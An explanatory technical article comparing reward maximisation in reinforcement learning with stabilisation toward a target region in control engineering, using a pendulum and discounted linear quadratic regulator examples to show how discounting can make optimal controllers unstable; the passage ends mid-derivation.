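# Maximising reward versus driving a system to a target region in safety-critical control

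## What do the two objectives ask a controller to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward for each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Control engineering is the older discipline of making machines settle where their operators want them and stay there, such as an aircraft at its altitude or a robot arm at its set position. Engineers now train controllers by reinforcement learning too, so both ideas of success can apply to the same machine. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018) call the difference philosophical in *Reinforcement learning for control*, a review for control engineers. AI researchers take a reward function as given, whatever it means, and study performance against it, while control researchers start from stability and use rewards, if at all, mostly to encode it.

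The difference between maximising reward and reaching a target region matters a good deal in a power plant, or in a robot that works next to people, where a high average score doesn't make up for sometimes failing to settle. It hardly matters for a program that plays board games.

### A pendulum and its reward

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use a simulated pendulum that is simple enough to follow by hand. A rod one metre long, with a mass of one kilogram, turns on a motor. The task is to swing it up and keep it upright. At step $k$ the system has a state $s_k$, here the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\omega$. The controller picks an action $a_k$, here a motor torque $\tau$ between −2 and 2 newton-metres. The dynamics then fix what happens next:

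$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = 15\sin\theta + 3\tau$$

The simulator advances these equations twenty times a second. Gravity contributes up to 15 to the acceleration and the motor at most 6, so the motor can hold the rod still only within about 24 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down. To raise the rod from the bottom, the controller must rock it back and forth to build up speed.

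The rule that picks the action from the state is the policy, $a_k = \pi(s_k)$. Engineers also call it the controller, and in current practice it is often a neural network. After each action the policy earns a reward:

$$r = -\theta^2 - 0.1\,\omega^2 - 0.001\,\tau^2$$

with the angle measured the short way round. The best possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands upright and still with the motor off. Hanging motionless earns $-\pi^2$, about −9.9, at every step. Control engineers usually write the same quantity with the sign reversed, as a stage cost $c = -r$, and minimise it. Nothing of substance changes.

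One reward describes one moment. To score a whole run, reinforcement learning adds the rewards up, usually with the later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

This sum is the discounted return, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pendulum that hangs motionless forever has a return of about −987. Without discounting, its return would diverge to minus infinity. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a 2026 survey, treats the run as one that may end at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For the pendulum, the horizon is five seconds when $\gamma = 0.99$, but only half a second when $\gamma = 0.9$, which is less than a third of the time it takes to make one small back-and-forth swing.

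The horizon matters because swinging up lowers the reward before raising it. Even with the motor at full torque, the last swing has to pass the bottom at about 5 radians per second or more, and the reward at that instant is about −12.3, worse than for hanging still. If $\gamma$ is too small, the later gain at the top may not outweigh this loss, and an optimal policy can then be unstable.

The expected return from a given state under a given policy is the value function:

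$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The expectation is there because the dynamics, or the policy itself, may involve chance. Averaging once more, over the starting states, gives the standard objective of reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0}\big[v^\pi(s_0)\big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of each run's starting state. Malaniya and colleagues' simulator draws the initial angle uniformly from the full circle and the initial angular velocity uniformly between −1 and 1.

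The ranking of policies depends on that last average. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that value functions alone only partly order policies, since one policy may do better from some states and worse from others. If the designer can choose the action at every state separately, there is a policy that is best from every state. A neural network of limited size usually cannot represent that policy, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each state. Naik and colleagues reject discounting altogether for tasks that continue without resets, where the starting states deserve no special weight. That objection mostly does not apply to a pendulum that the experimenter resets for every run.

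### Reaching, holding, avoiding

An operator who has never heard of rewards would describe the task differently: get the pendulum upright and keep it there. To make this exact, name a target region $G$, a set of acceptable states. For the pendulum, Malaniya and colleagues take the states within about 2.9 degrees of upright and with an angular velocity of at most 0.3 radians per second. The distance from a state to the region is

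$$d_G(s) = \inf_{s' \in G} \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

which is zero inside the region and positive outside. Name also a set $F$ of forbidden states, which may be empty. An operator can then make three separate demands of a run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textbf{reach:}\quad & s_k \in G \ \text{ for some } k\\
\textbf{hold:}\quad & s_k \in G \ \text{ for all } k \ge K, \text{ for some } K\\
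\textbf{avoid:}\quad & s_k \notin F \ \text{ for all } k \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

A controller that holds a system in a target region must also reach it, but a controller can reach the region without holding the system there. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mass on a line that can be pushed with limited force in either direction, where the target is a single position, at any speed. A stabilising policy brings the mass to the target and keeps it there. The policy that minimises the time of first arrival gets the mass there sooner, but at speed, so it overshoots and turns back. It repeats this forever, satisfying "reach" each time it passes the target.

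The velocity limit in the pendulum's target region rules out the crudest version of this, in which the rod whirls through the top. But a rod can still drift over the top slowly enough to count as inside the region, and then fall down the other side.

Definitions of holding differ in detail, but all those described here concern the whole future of a run. Many papers require only the limit $d_G(s_k) \to 0$. This is slightly weaker because a run can approach the region for ever without entering it, though it will still enter any slightly larger region in finite time and stay there. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a stricter "reach-avoid-stay" property, with one deadline $T$ for all starting states. When chance is involved, Malaniya and colleagues require the limit to hold with probability at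 least $1-\varepsilon$ from every starting state.

### Stability and how to certify it

Engineers mean more by stability than convergence. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, uses the textbook example of a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back after a push, and a ball on top of a hill, which does not. An upright pendulum is like the ball on the hill, and the controller has to make it return to upright after a push, as the ball in the bowl returns to the bottom.

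The formal definition has two parts, as in the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. With distance to the target region in place of distance to a point, a region is asymptotically stable under a policy if

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is } \delta > 0: \quad d_G(s_0) < \delta \ \Rightarrow\ d_G(s_k) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } k,\\
&\text{and there is } \rho > 0: \quad d_G(s_0) < \rho \ \Rightarrow\ d_G(s_k) \to 0.
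\end{aligned}
$$

The first line means that small deviations stay small, and the second that they die out. Neither follows from the other, and Buşoniu and colleagues stress that engineers have to impose them independently. For example, a policy could respond to the slightest nudge from upright by letting the rod fall all the way round and catching it when it comes up again. Every run would converge to upright, but the behaviour would be unstable because a nudge of a hundredth of a degree would produce a 360-degree swing.

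A single inequality can carry both parts:

$$d_G(s_k) \le \beta\big(d_G(s_0), k\big)$$

Here $\beta$ bounds the system's distance from the target throughout the run. It is zero when the starting distance is zero, grows with that distance, and shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. When the inequality holds from every starting state with the same $\beta$, an engineer can use it to find upper limits on how far the system will stray from the target and how long it will take to come within a given distance of it.

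Real controllers often fall a little short of this. A policy that is slightly wrong near the top may leave the rod trembling within half a degree of where it should be. Practical stability is the name for the weaker guarantee:

$$d_G(s_k) \le \beta\big(d_G(s_0), k\big) + \delta$$

with the condition that the designer can make the leftover $\delta$ as small as desired by tuning. What there is to tune depends on the method. In *Optimistic planning for the near-optimal control of nonlinear switched discrete-time systems* (2019), which proves a guarantee of this kind for a planner with discounted costs, the settings are the discount factor and the length of the plan. Whether $\delta$ matters depends on the machine. Half a degree is nothing for a toy pendulum, and might be too much for a surgical instrument.

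The definition of asymptotic stability also leaves open how far away a run may start. The set of starting states from which a policy does bring the system to the target is its region of attraction:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \{\, s_0 : d_G(s_k) \to 0 \text{ under } \pi \,\}$$

A simple balancing controller for the pendulum has a small region of attraction around the top, because its motor is too weak to overcome gravity once the rod leans too far. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives a simpler example, $\dot x = -x + x^3$, with the target at zero. Its region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, excluding the endpoints. A state that starts at 0.99 returns to zero, but one that starts at 1.01 goes to infinity.

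Working out every run from every starting state is hopeless for most systems. A Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary. It is a function $L$ of the state with

$$L(s) = 0 \text{ on } G, \qquad L(s) > 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad L(s_{k+1}) < L(s_k) \text{ whenever } s_k \notin G$$

plus some technical conditions on continuity and growth. Think of $L$ as height in a landscape whose only valley floor is the target. If every step goes downhill, the run has to end up in the valley, and nobody needs to know the route. In the example from Tedrake, $L = \tfrac12 x^2$ changes at the rate $-x^2 + x^4$, which is negative exactly when $x$ lies strictly between −1 and 1 and is not zero, so this one function recovers the whole region of attraction.

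For a pendulum with friction and no motor, mechanical energy almost works as a Lyapunov function. It never rises, and the rod comes to rest at the bottom. It does not work for the upright task, because potential energy is highest there, so the designer has to find another function. Finding one is the hard part of the method, but Tedrake explains that it is still easier than solving an optimal control problem. The optimal cost from each state onwards has to fall at exactly the rate of the stage cost everywhere, while a Lyapunov function may fall at any rate.

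### One number against every trajectory

With the terms in place, the two objectives fit on two lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textbf{return:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^\infty \gamma^k r_k\Big]\\
\textbf{target:}\quad & \text{for every } s_0 \in S_0:\quad d_G(s_k) \to 0 \ \text{ and }\ s_k \notin F \text{ for all } k
\end{aligned}
$$

where $S_0$ is the set of starting states that matter. Even the ingredients differ. The standard formulation of reinforcement learning lists states, actions, dynamics, a starting distribution and a reward, with no target anywhere. The list that Quan gives for what he calls stabilization learning has a target set and a distance, and no reward.

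The important difference is that the first line averages over starting states, while the second must hold for every one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A swings the pendulum up quickly from 95% of starting states, with a return of −150, and fails to raise it from the other 5%, with a return of −987. Its average return is about −192. Policy B is slower but gets the rod up from every starting state, with a return of −200 each time. A has the better average return, but it fails the target requirement and B meets it. A would still fail even if it were faster from the 95% of states where it succeeds.

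A policy might apply zero torque when the rod hangs at rest exactly at the bottom, so the rod never leaves that state. If the starting distribution is spread over the full circle, that single state has probability zero, and the failure does not lower the average return. Yet every real pendulum is in that state before someone switches on the motor.

The yes-or-no requirement has a weakness too, because it doesn't distinguish good controllers from mediocre ones. A policy that takes a minute to raise the rod satisfies it as fully as one that takes three seconds. Return is the natural way to choose between such policies, so Malaniya and colleagues treat arrival as a constraint and improve return subject to it. So and Fan get a graded objective differently, by looking for the policy that meets the requirement from the largest possible set of starting states.

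A simulator run lasts 200 steps, or ten seconds, and no finite run can confirm a statement about a limit. Experimenters therefore choose a finite criterion, such as being inside the target region over the last part of the run, and report the share of test runs that meet it, called the goal-reaching rate. A rate of 100% over a thousand runs is good evidence about starting states like those tested, but it does not prove the "for every" statement above.

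The two objectives can still be compatible. The pendulum's reward is highest at the upright position, so a high return and an upright rod tend to go together, and under suitable conditions maximising the return ensures that the rod reaches upright. Malaniya and colleagues assume such a link between reward and target, and warn that without it the two objectives may conflict.

### Arriving is one thing, staying out of danger another

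The target line above contains two independent demands. Suppose there is a glass shelf beside the pendulum, level with the pivot on the right-hand side. A policy that swings the rod up through the shelf and balances it has stabilised the system but broken the glass. If the motor stays off and the rod rests at the bottom, the glass is safe but the rod never gets up. Meng and colleagues note that, in general, a system may be able to reach its target only by crossing an unsafe region. They therefore define "stability with safety guarantee" by two conditions, convergence and avoidance, which must both hold from the same starting states.

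A barrier function certifies that a system avoids a forbidden set. In Tedrake's version, it is a function $B$ of the state that never increases along a run and is positive throughout the forbidden set, so a run that starts where $B$ is negative can never enter that set. A barrier function closely resembles a Lyapunov function, but it need not have a minimum at a target state, so it doesn't establish where the system ends up.

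In real tasks, the target is often right next to the danger. In one of So and Fan's test problems, a simulated F-16 fighter has to settle at a low altitude inside a flight corridor without touching the ground, the side walls or the ceiling. Descending towards the target also brings it closer to the ground. In such places, there may be no action that both brings the system closer to its target and keeps it out of the forbidden set, so the controller has to give up one or the other. Meng and colleagues note that some designers decide in advance, by making safety a hard constraint and arrival a soft one. Such a controller may keep the system safe but stop short of the target and wait there indefinitely.

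## How can discounting make an unstable controller optimal?

For one large class of problems, minimising the total cost without discounting always gives a stable controller. These are the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problems, in which the dynamics are linear and the stage cost is quadratic in the state $x$ and the action $u$:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad c_k = x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k$$

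The target is the single state $x = 0$, and the optimal policy is a fixed matrix times the state, $u = Kx$. In their lecture slides *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, Chen and Tomizuka prove that this policy brings the state to zero in every run if two conditions hold.

Stabilisability means the actions can influence every part of the state that would not die out by itself. If they cannot influence some growing part, no policy can stabilise the system. Detectability means every part of the state that would not die out by itself affects the stage cost. Chen and Tomizuka show why detectability matters with the system $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$ and a cost of $u^2$ alone. Doing nothing is optimal because it gives zero cost, but the state then doubles at every step.

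The proof uses the optimal cost from each state onwards, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, as a Lyapunov function. Without discounting, $V(x_k) = c_k + V(x_{k+1})$, so $V$ falls at each step by exactly the stage cost. With discounting, the relation becomes $V(x_k) = c_k + \gamma V(x_{k+1})$. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, rearrange it to

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) = \frac{(1-\gamma)V(x_k) - c_k}{\gamma}$$

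With discounting, $V$ rises whenever the stage cost is smaller than $(1-\gamma)V(x_k)$, so the classical proof no longer guarantees stability. A rise in $V$ doesn't by itself make the system unstable, and some extra conditions on $V$ rule instability out. Without them, the optimal controller can be unstable, as a one-dimensional example shows.

### A system that doubles at every step

The example comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. It is the same doubling system, but with a cost on the state as well:

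$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, \qquad c_k = x_k^2 + u_k^2$$

Both classical conditions hold, since the action moves the state directly and the cost includes the state. To find the optimal policy, write the optimal discounted cost as $V(x) = Px^2$ for some number $P$. It has to satisfy

$$Px^2 = \min_u \big\{ x^2 + u^2 + \gamma P(2x+u)^2 \big\}$$

The derivative with respect to $u$ is zero when $u + \gamma P(2x+u) = 0$, which gives the optimal action and the next state:

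$$u = -\frac{2\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}\,x, \qquad x_{k+1} = F x_k \quad\text{with}\quad F = \frac{2}{1+\gamma P}$$

The number $F$ decides everything. If it is below 1, the state shrinks to zero, and if it is above 1, the state grows without limit. Putting the optimal action back into the equation for $P$ leaves

$$P = 1 + \frac{4\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma P^2 + (1-5\gamma)P - 1 = 0$$

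This is the discounted Riccati equation for the scalar system. The note *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) derives the version for matrices in the same way:

$$P = Q + \gamma A^\top P A - \gamma^2 A^\top P B\,(R + \gamma B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

The quadratic has one positive and one negative root, and only the positive one can be a total of non-negative costs. A learning algorithm may not find the positive root. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that such equations have many solutions when the state is continuous, at most one of which gives a stable system, and shows that learning methods can settle on an unstable one. That can happen without discounting, but with discounting even the correct root can give an unstable system.

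The state shrinks only if $\gamma P > 1$. When $\gamma P = 1$, the Riccati equation gives $P = 1 + 4/2 = 3$, so $\gamma = 1/3$. Since $\gamma P$ grows with $\gamma$, the optimal policy stabilises the system exactly when $\gamma > 1/3$.

| $\gamma$ | $P$ | Optimal action | $F$ | State after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.236 | $-0.618x$ | 1.382 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 3 | $-x$ | 1 | 1 |
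| 0.5 | 3.562 | $-1.281x$ | 0.719 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 4.229 | $-1.614x$ | 0.386 | 0.00007 |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the optimal policy lets the state grow 25-fold in ten steps. The squared state grows by a factor of 1.91 per step, but discounting multiplies the weight on cost by 0.2 per step, so each step adds only 38% as much to the total as the step before. The total is therefore finite, at $2.236x^2$. This is about 11% lower than the total for the policy $u = -x$, which holds the state where it is and has a cost of $2x^2$ at every step, or $2.5x^2$ in total after discounting.

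*The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) gave an early warning of this in economics, where discounting is routine. Ku, Athans and Varaiya studied linear models whose coefficients vary at random, and found a range of uncertainty in which an optimal discounted policy exists but leaves the system unstable. No linear policy could have stabilised the system in that range. They advised a separate stability analysis whenever a cost is discounted. The doubling system has no randomness and many policies would stabilise it, but none of them is optimal at $\gamma = 0.2$. They were therefore too optimistic in thinking that stability and optimality would not conflict in linear quadratic problems if the coefficients were certain.

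### The optimum stabilises a shrunken system

A change of variables explains where the instability comes from. Gaitsgory and colleagues multiply the state and action at step $k$ by $\gamma^{k/2}$:

$$\hat x_k = \gamma^{k/2} x_k, \qquad \hat u_k = \gamma^{k/2} u_k$$

Because the cost is quadratic, the two factors of $\gamma^{k/2}$ combine into exactly the discount $\gamma^k$. The discounted cost of the original run is therefore the undiscounted cost of the rescaled one, which follows

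$$\hat x_{k+1} = \sqrt\gamma A\,\hat x_k + \sqrt\gamma B\,\hat u_k$$

So a discounted LQR problem is an ordinary LQR problem for a system whose matrices have shrunk by $\sqrt\gamma$. The classical guarantee still holds, but for the shrunken system. It ensures that $\hat x_k$ goes to zero, whereas the real state is $\hat x_k$ divided by $\gamma^{k/2}$, a number that also goes to zero. In the scalar case the guarantee says only that

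$$|F| < \frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the scaled version of the doubling system is $\hat x_{k+1} = 0.894\hat x_k + 0.447\hat u_k$, which decays without any control. The optimal policy makes it decay faster, multiplying $\hat x_k$ by 0.618 at each step. In the original system, the same policy multiplies the state by $0.618/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.382$ at each step, so the state grows.

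The same thing happens in more dimensions. Gaitsgory and colleagues couple two doubling states, with a separate action on each, and calculate that the optimal policy loses stability when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.311. In continuous time, as You and colleagues prove, discounting by $e^{-t/\tau}$ effectively subtracts $1/(2\tau)$ from the growth rate of every part of the state. An instability that grows more slowly than $1/(2\tau)$ therefore decays in the discounted problem, and the optimal policy need not remove it.

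*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) uses this defect to find a stabilising policy. Many learning algorithms for LQR must start from a policy with finite cost, which is hard to find when the system is unstable and unknown. If $\gamma$ is small enough, applying no control has a finite cost; for the doubling system, any $\gamma$ below 1/4 is small enough. The algorithm starts with no control and a small $\gamma$, improves the policy, raises $\gamma$ a little, and repeats until $\gamma$ reaches 1 and the policy stabilises the real system.

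Another way out is to keep $\gamma$ and change the cost. Zoboli, Andrieu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Policies with local LQR guarantees for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems*, show that for any $\gamma$ above zero, the weights

$$Q_\gamma = \gamma Q + (1-\gamma)P, \qquad R_\gamma = \gamma R$$

where $P$ now solves the undiscounted Riccati equation, make the discounted optimum identical to the undiscounted one. For the doubling system with $\gamma = 0.2$, this means raising the weight on the state from 1 to 3.59 and lowering the weight on the action from 1 to 0.2. The optimal policy then multiplies the state by 0.382 per step, as it would without discounting. The catch is that the designer must already have solved the undiscounted problem, which takes a model of the system. So discounting does not force anyone to accept an unstable optimum, but a stage cost that is perfectly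 sensible without discounting may no longer be sensible with it.

### Raising the discount factor can make things worse

In the doubling system, the optimal policy is stable for every $\gamma$ above a single threshold. This isn't true of all systems, so an engineer who finds a stable optimum at one discount factor can't assume the optimum is stable at every higher one. In one two-dimensional system with a single actuator and the stage cost $2x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 + 5u^2$, the optimal policy is stable when $\gamma$ is very small, unstable when $\gamma$ lies between 0.02 and 0.12, and stable again above that. Inside the unstable range, some stabilising policies have a discounted cost within 0.1% of the optimum.

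To see how this can happen, take an invented system in which every action has two effects. An output $y$, which should be zero, moves by the amount of the action at the next step, and by twice that amount in the opposite direction one step later:

$$y_{k+1} = u_k - 2u_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = y_k^2 + 0.08\,u_k^2$$

The state consists of two numbers, the current output and the last action. If the controller does nothing, the output reaches zero within two steps, so the system is stable by itself.

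Each action affects three terms of the total cost: its own penalty and two later outputs. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives an optimal policy of the form $u_k = s\,u_{k-1}$, where $s$ is the smaller root of

$$2\gamma^2 s^2 - (0.08 + \gamma + 4\gamma^2)\,s + 2\gamma = 0$$

The root is 0.73 for $\gamma = 0.05$, 1.15 for $\gamma = 0.2$, 0.88 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.49 for $\gamma = 0.99$. It exceeds 1 for every $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and the actions grow without limit in that range.

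When $\gamma$ is 0.05, even the next output has little weight, so the policy acts weakly and the system settles much as it would without control. When $\gamma$ is 0.2, the optimal policy uses each new action to cancel a good part of the last action's delayed effect. The new action's own delayed effect comes two steps ahead, where the weight is only 0.04, so each correction creates a bigger error to correct. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the weight two steps ahead is 0.25, which is enough to stop the errors from growing.

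In the middle range, the optimal policy destabilises a system that would have come to rest if left alone, and it gains very little by doing so. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the stable policy $s = 0.99$ has a cost only about 3% higher than the optimum. A learning algorithm that compares noisy estimates of return might not be able to distinguish the two policies.

### Discount factors in seconds

The thresholds so far are low, and researchers train robots with $\gamma$ well above 0.2. Three 2026 papers on humanoid robots all use $\gamma = 0.99$ with fifty actions a second: *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026). Other papers use similar values. For example, *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025)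 uses 0.995 for most of its simulated control tasks and 0.98 for a humanoid.

A threshold of 1/3 looks comfortably far from 0.99, but the comparison is misleading, because $\gamma$ is a discount per step and steps differ in length. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish the number of steps from physical time and convert between them. If a step lasts $\delta t$ seconds, an event $t$ seconds ahead has the weight

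$$\gamma^{\,t/\delta t}$$

At fifty steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty one second ahead counts 0.605 times as much as the same penalty now. A penalty ten seconds ahead counts $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, times as much.

The bound $|F| < 1/\sqrt\gamma$ translates into seconds too. In an LQR problem it limits how fast a deviation can double under the optimal policy:

| $\gamma$, at 50 steps a second | Effective horizon | Weight of an event 10 s ahead | A deviation cannot double in less than |
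|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 s | 0.00004 | 1.4 s |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 0.0066 | 2.8 s |
| 0.995 | 4 s | 0.08 | 5.5 s |
| 0.999 | 20 s | 0.61 | 28 s |

The last column gives a limit, not a prediction, since most optimal policies do better and shrink the deviation. But discounted optimality alone guarantees only that limit.

Tallec and colleagues point out that shortening the time step without changing $\gamma$ makes the policy more short-sighted. The controller in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* is an extreme case. It adjusts the magnetic coils of a fusion device ten thousand times a second. Its discount is also 0.99, so its effective horizon is a hundredth of a second, although most simulated training runs lasted one second. To match the humanoids' two seconds, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99995. The controller still worked on the real device. Its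 reward measures the error in the plasma's shape and current at every step, so a policy that lets the plasma drift starts to lose reward almost at once.

### What raises the threshold

For a general scalar system $x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k$ with $a > 1$ and stage cost $qx^2 + ru^2$, the calculation that gave 1/3 gives

$$\gamma^* = \frac{a-1}{a(a-1) + b^2 q/r}$$

and the optimal policy stabilises the system only for $\gamma$ above $\gamma^*$. Costly actuation, meaning a large $r$, raises the threshold. In the doubling system it goes from 0.33 to 0.48 when the weight on the action rises from 1 to 10, and approaches 0.5 as that weight grows further.

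As the instability gets faster, the threshold rises and then falls. With $b = q = r = 1$, it is 0.286 for $a = 1.5$, 0.333 for $a = 2$, and 0.286 for $a = 3$. When the state triples at every step, such a large penalty builds up within the horizon that stopping the growth is optimal even for a short-sighted policy. With a slower instability, most of the penalty may fall after the horizon.

The formula also shows that the doubling system's low threshold depends heavily on its long step. Suppose each step lasts one second. With a controller that acts fifty times a second and the same stage cost, the same physical system has $a = 1.014$ and $b = 0.014$, and its threshold is 0.973, just below the 0.98 in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*.

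The discount factor needed for stability can exceed 0.99 if the instability is slower and actuation is penalised more heavily. Suppose the state obeys $\dot x = 0.2x + u$, so that it doubles every 3.5 seconds without control, and the stage cost is $x^2 + 100u^2$. At fifty steps a second, the threshold is 0.995. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and the state doubles every five seconds. This would be easy to overlook in a test lasting two or three seconds.

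Simulated benchmarks often lack these features. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) tests policies trained with a discounted objective on seven simulated tasks, including swinging up double pendulums, flying a quadcopter and steadying a humanoid. The policies learned to reach the target, brake and stay there in all seven. The rewards depend on position and, in some runs, velocity, with no penalty for actuation. This result is consistent with the scalar formula, whose threshold falls to zero as $r$ does.

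Free actuation is no protection when the consequences of an action come late. Take the invented system with two effects again, but let the second, opposite effect follow $d$ steps after the first instead of one. The optimal policy is then stable only if

$$\gamma^d > \tfrac12\Big(1 - \frac{0.08}{\gamma}\Big)$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy is stable only if the weight on the late effect exceeds 0.46, and a smaller penalty on actuation would raise this threshold towards 0.5. At fifty steps a second, the weight falls below 0.46 once the delay reaches 78 steps, or about 1.6 seconds. If the delay is two seconds, the optimal policy makes the actions grow by a fifth every two seconds, even though the output would settle at zero if the controller did nothing.

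## When does maximising discounted reward stabilise the system anyway?

For a wide class of rewards, the optimal policy is stable whenever the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the system. The proof is short and gives an estimate of the threshold, but this estimate is often much too high.

### When the optimal cost falls at every step

Write $x$ for the current state, $u$ for the optimal action and $x'$ for the next state. The formula for the change in the optimal discounted cost $V$ in LQR problems holds for nonlinear systems and other stage costs too, because it only rearranges the Bellman equation, $V(x) = c(x,u) + \gamma V(x')$:

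$$V(x') - V(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)V(x) - c(x,u)}{\gamma}$$

So $V$ falls whenever the stage cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V(x)$. If this holds at every state outside the target, $V$ is a Lyapunov function and the optimal policy is stable. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, the remaining cost $V(x)$ must be less than the present stage cost times the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it must be less than 100 times the present stage cost.

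At $\gamma = 1$ the condition holds for any stage cost that is positive away from the target. Below 1, as Quan warns in *Stabilization Learning* (2026), the discount factor alone guarantees neither local stability nor even that the state stays bounded, so the proof needs a further condition. Gaitsgory and colleagues supply one. Suppose there is a constant $C$ such that, at every state,

$$V(x) \le C\,\min_u c(x,u)$$

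Then the stage cost is at least $V(x)/C$, and the Bellman equation gives

$$V(x') \le \frac{C-1}{C\gamma}\,V(x)$$

The factor in front is below 1 exactly when $\gamma > 1 - 1/C$, and $V$ then shrinks geometrically. The constant $C$ measures how hard the system is to settle, as a multiple of the current penalty. For the doubling system, $V(x) = Px^2$ and the smallest stage cost is $x^2$, so $C = P$. It never exceeds 4.24, and the condition holds for every $\gamma$ above 0.75.

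An engineer can bound $C$ without computing the optimal policy, because the cost of any other policy is an upper limit on $V$. Suppose some policy keeps the stage cost after $k$ steps below $K\sigma^k$ times its cheapest starting value, where $K$ allows for overshoot and $\sigma$ is the decay per step. Gaitsgory and colleagues show that $C$ is then at most $K/(1-\gamma\sigma)$, and the condition becomes

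$$\gamma > \frac{K-1}{K-\sigma}$$

Without overshoot, $K = 1$ and every discount factor satisfies the condition. If the cost can rise tenfold before it decays by 2% a step, $\gamma$ has to exceed 0.9978.

The pendulum does badly on this test because of overshoot. A rod at rest 30 degrees from upright leans too far for the motor to push it back, so it has to fall all the way round and come up on the other side. By a rough hand calculation, this takes 1.3 seconds and adds up to a total penalty of about 125, while the penalty at the start is only 0.27. So $C$ is at least 450, and the test requires $\gamma$ above 0.998, an effective horizon of more than twenty seconds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ rises as the rod starts to fall, so it isn't a Lyapunov function.

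### Room for an imperfect policy

Trained networks are never exactly optimal, but the equation for the change in $V$ also holds for any fixed policy if the optimal discounted cost is replaced with the policy's own, $V^\pi$. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) uses this to measure how bad a policy can be and still stabilise the system. A policy stabilises the system if $V^\pi(x)$ stays below the penalty on the state divided by $1-\gamma$, by at least some fixed proportion.

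When $\gamma$ is near 1, a policy can be far from optimal and still meet this condition. In the doubling system with $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $100x^2$ and the optimal cost is $4.23x^2$. The policy $u = -1.01x$, which shrinks the state by only 1% a step, has a cost of $68x^2$, about sixteen times the optimum but still below the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) shows that REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for improving a policy from sampled runs, is a special case of an update derived from a Lyapunov condition, with the stage cost as the Lyapunov function. Ordinary training can therefore push a policy towards stability even when stability is not an explicit objective, but REINFORCE does not check that the policy achieves it.

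The argument about imperfect policies holds only if the error shrinks along with the penalty as the state nears the target. A network with any error at the target itself breaks this condition. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove that, in this case, the system has a property called practical stability: it behaves like a stable system until it enters a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the error, and then stays in that neighbourhood.

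### Rewards that do not measure the distance to the target

So far the stage cost has been positive everywhere except at the target, but many sensible costs don't have this property. If the pendulum's reward were $-\theta^2$ alone, for example, the rod would incur no penalty at the instant it swung through the top, however fast it was moving.

Postoyan and colleagues replace positivity by a form of detectability for nonlinear systems. There must be a function $W$ of the state, never negative, that satisfies

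$$W(x') - W(x) \le -\alpha\big(d_G(x)\big) + \chi\big(c(x,u)\big)$$

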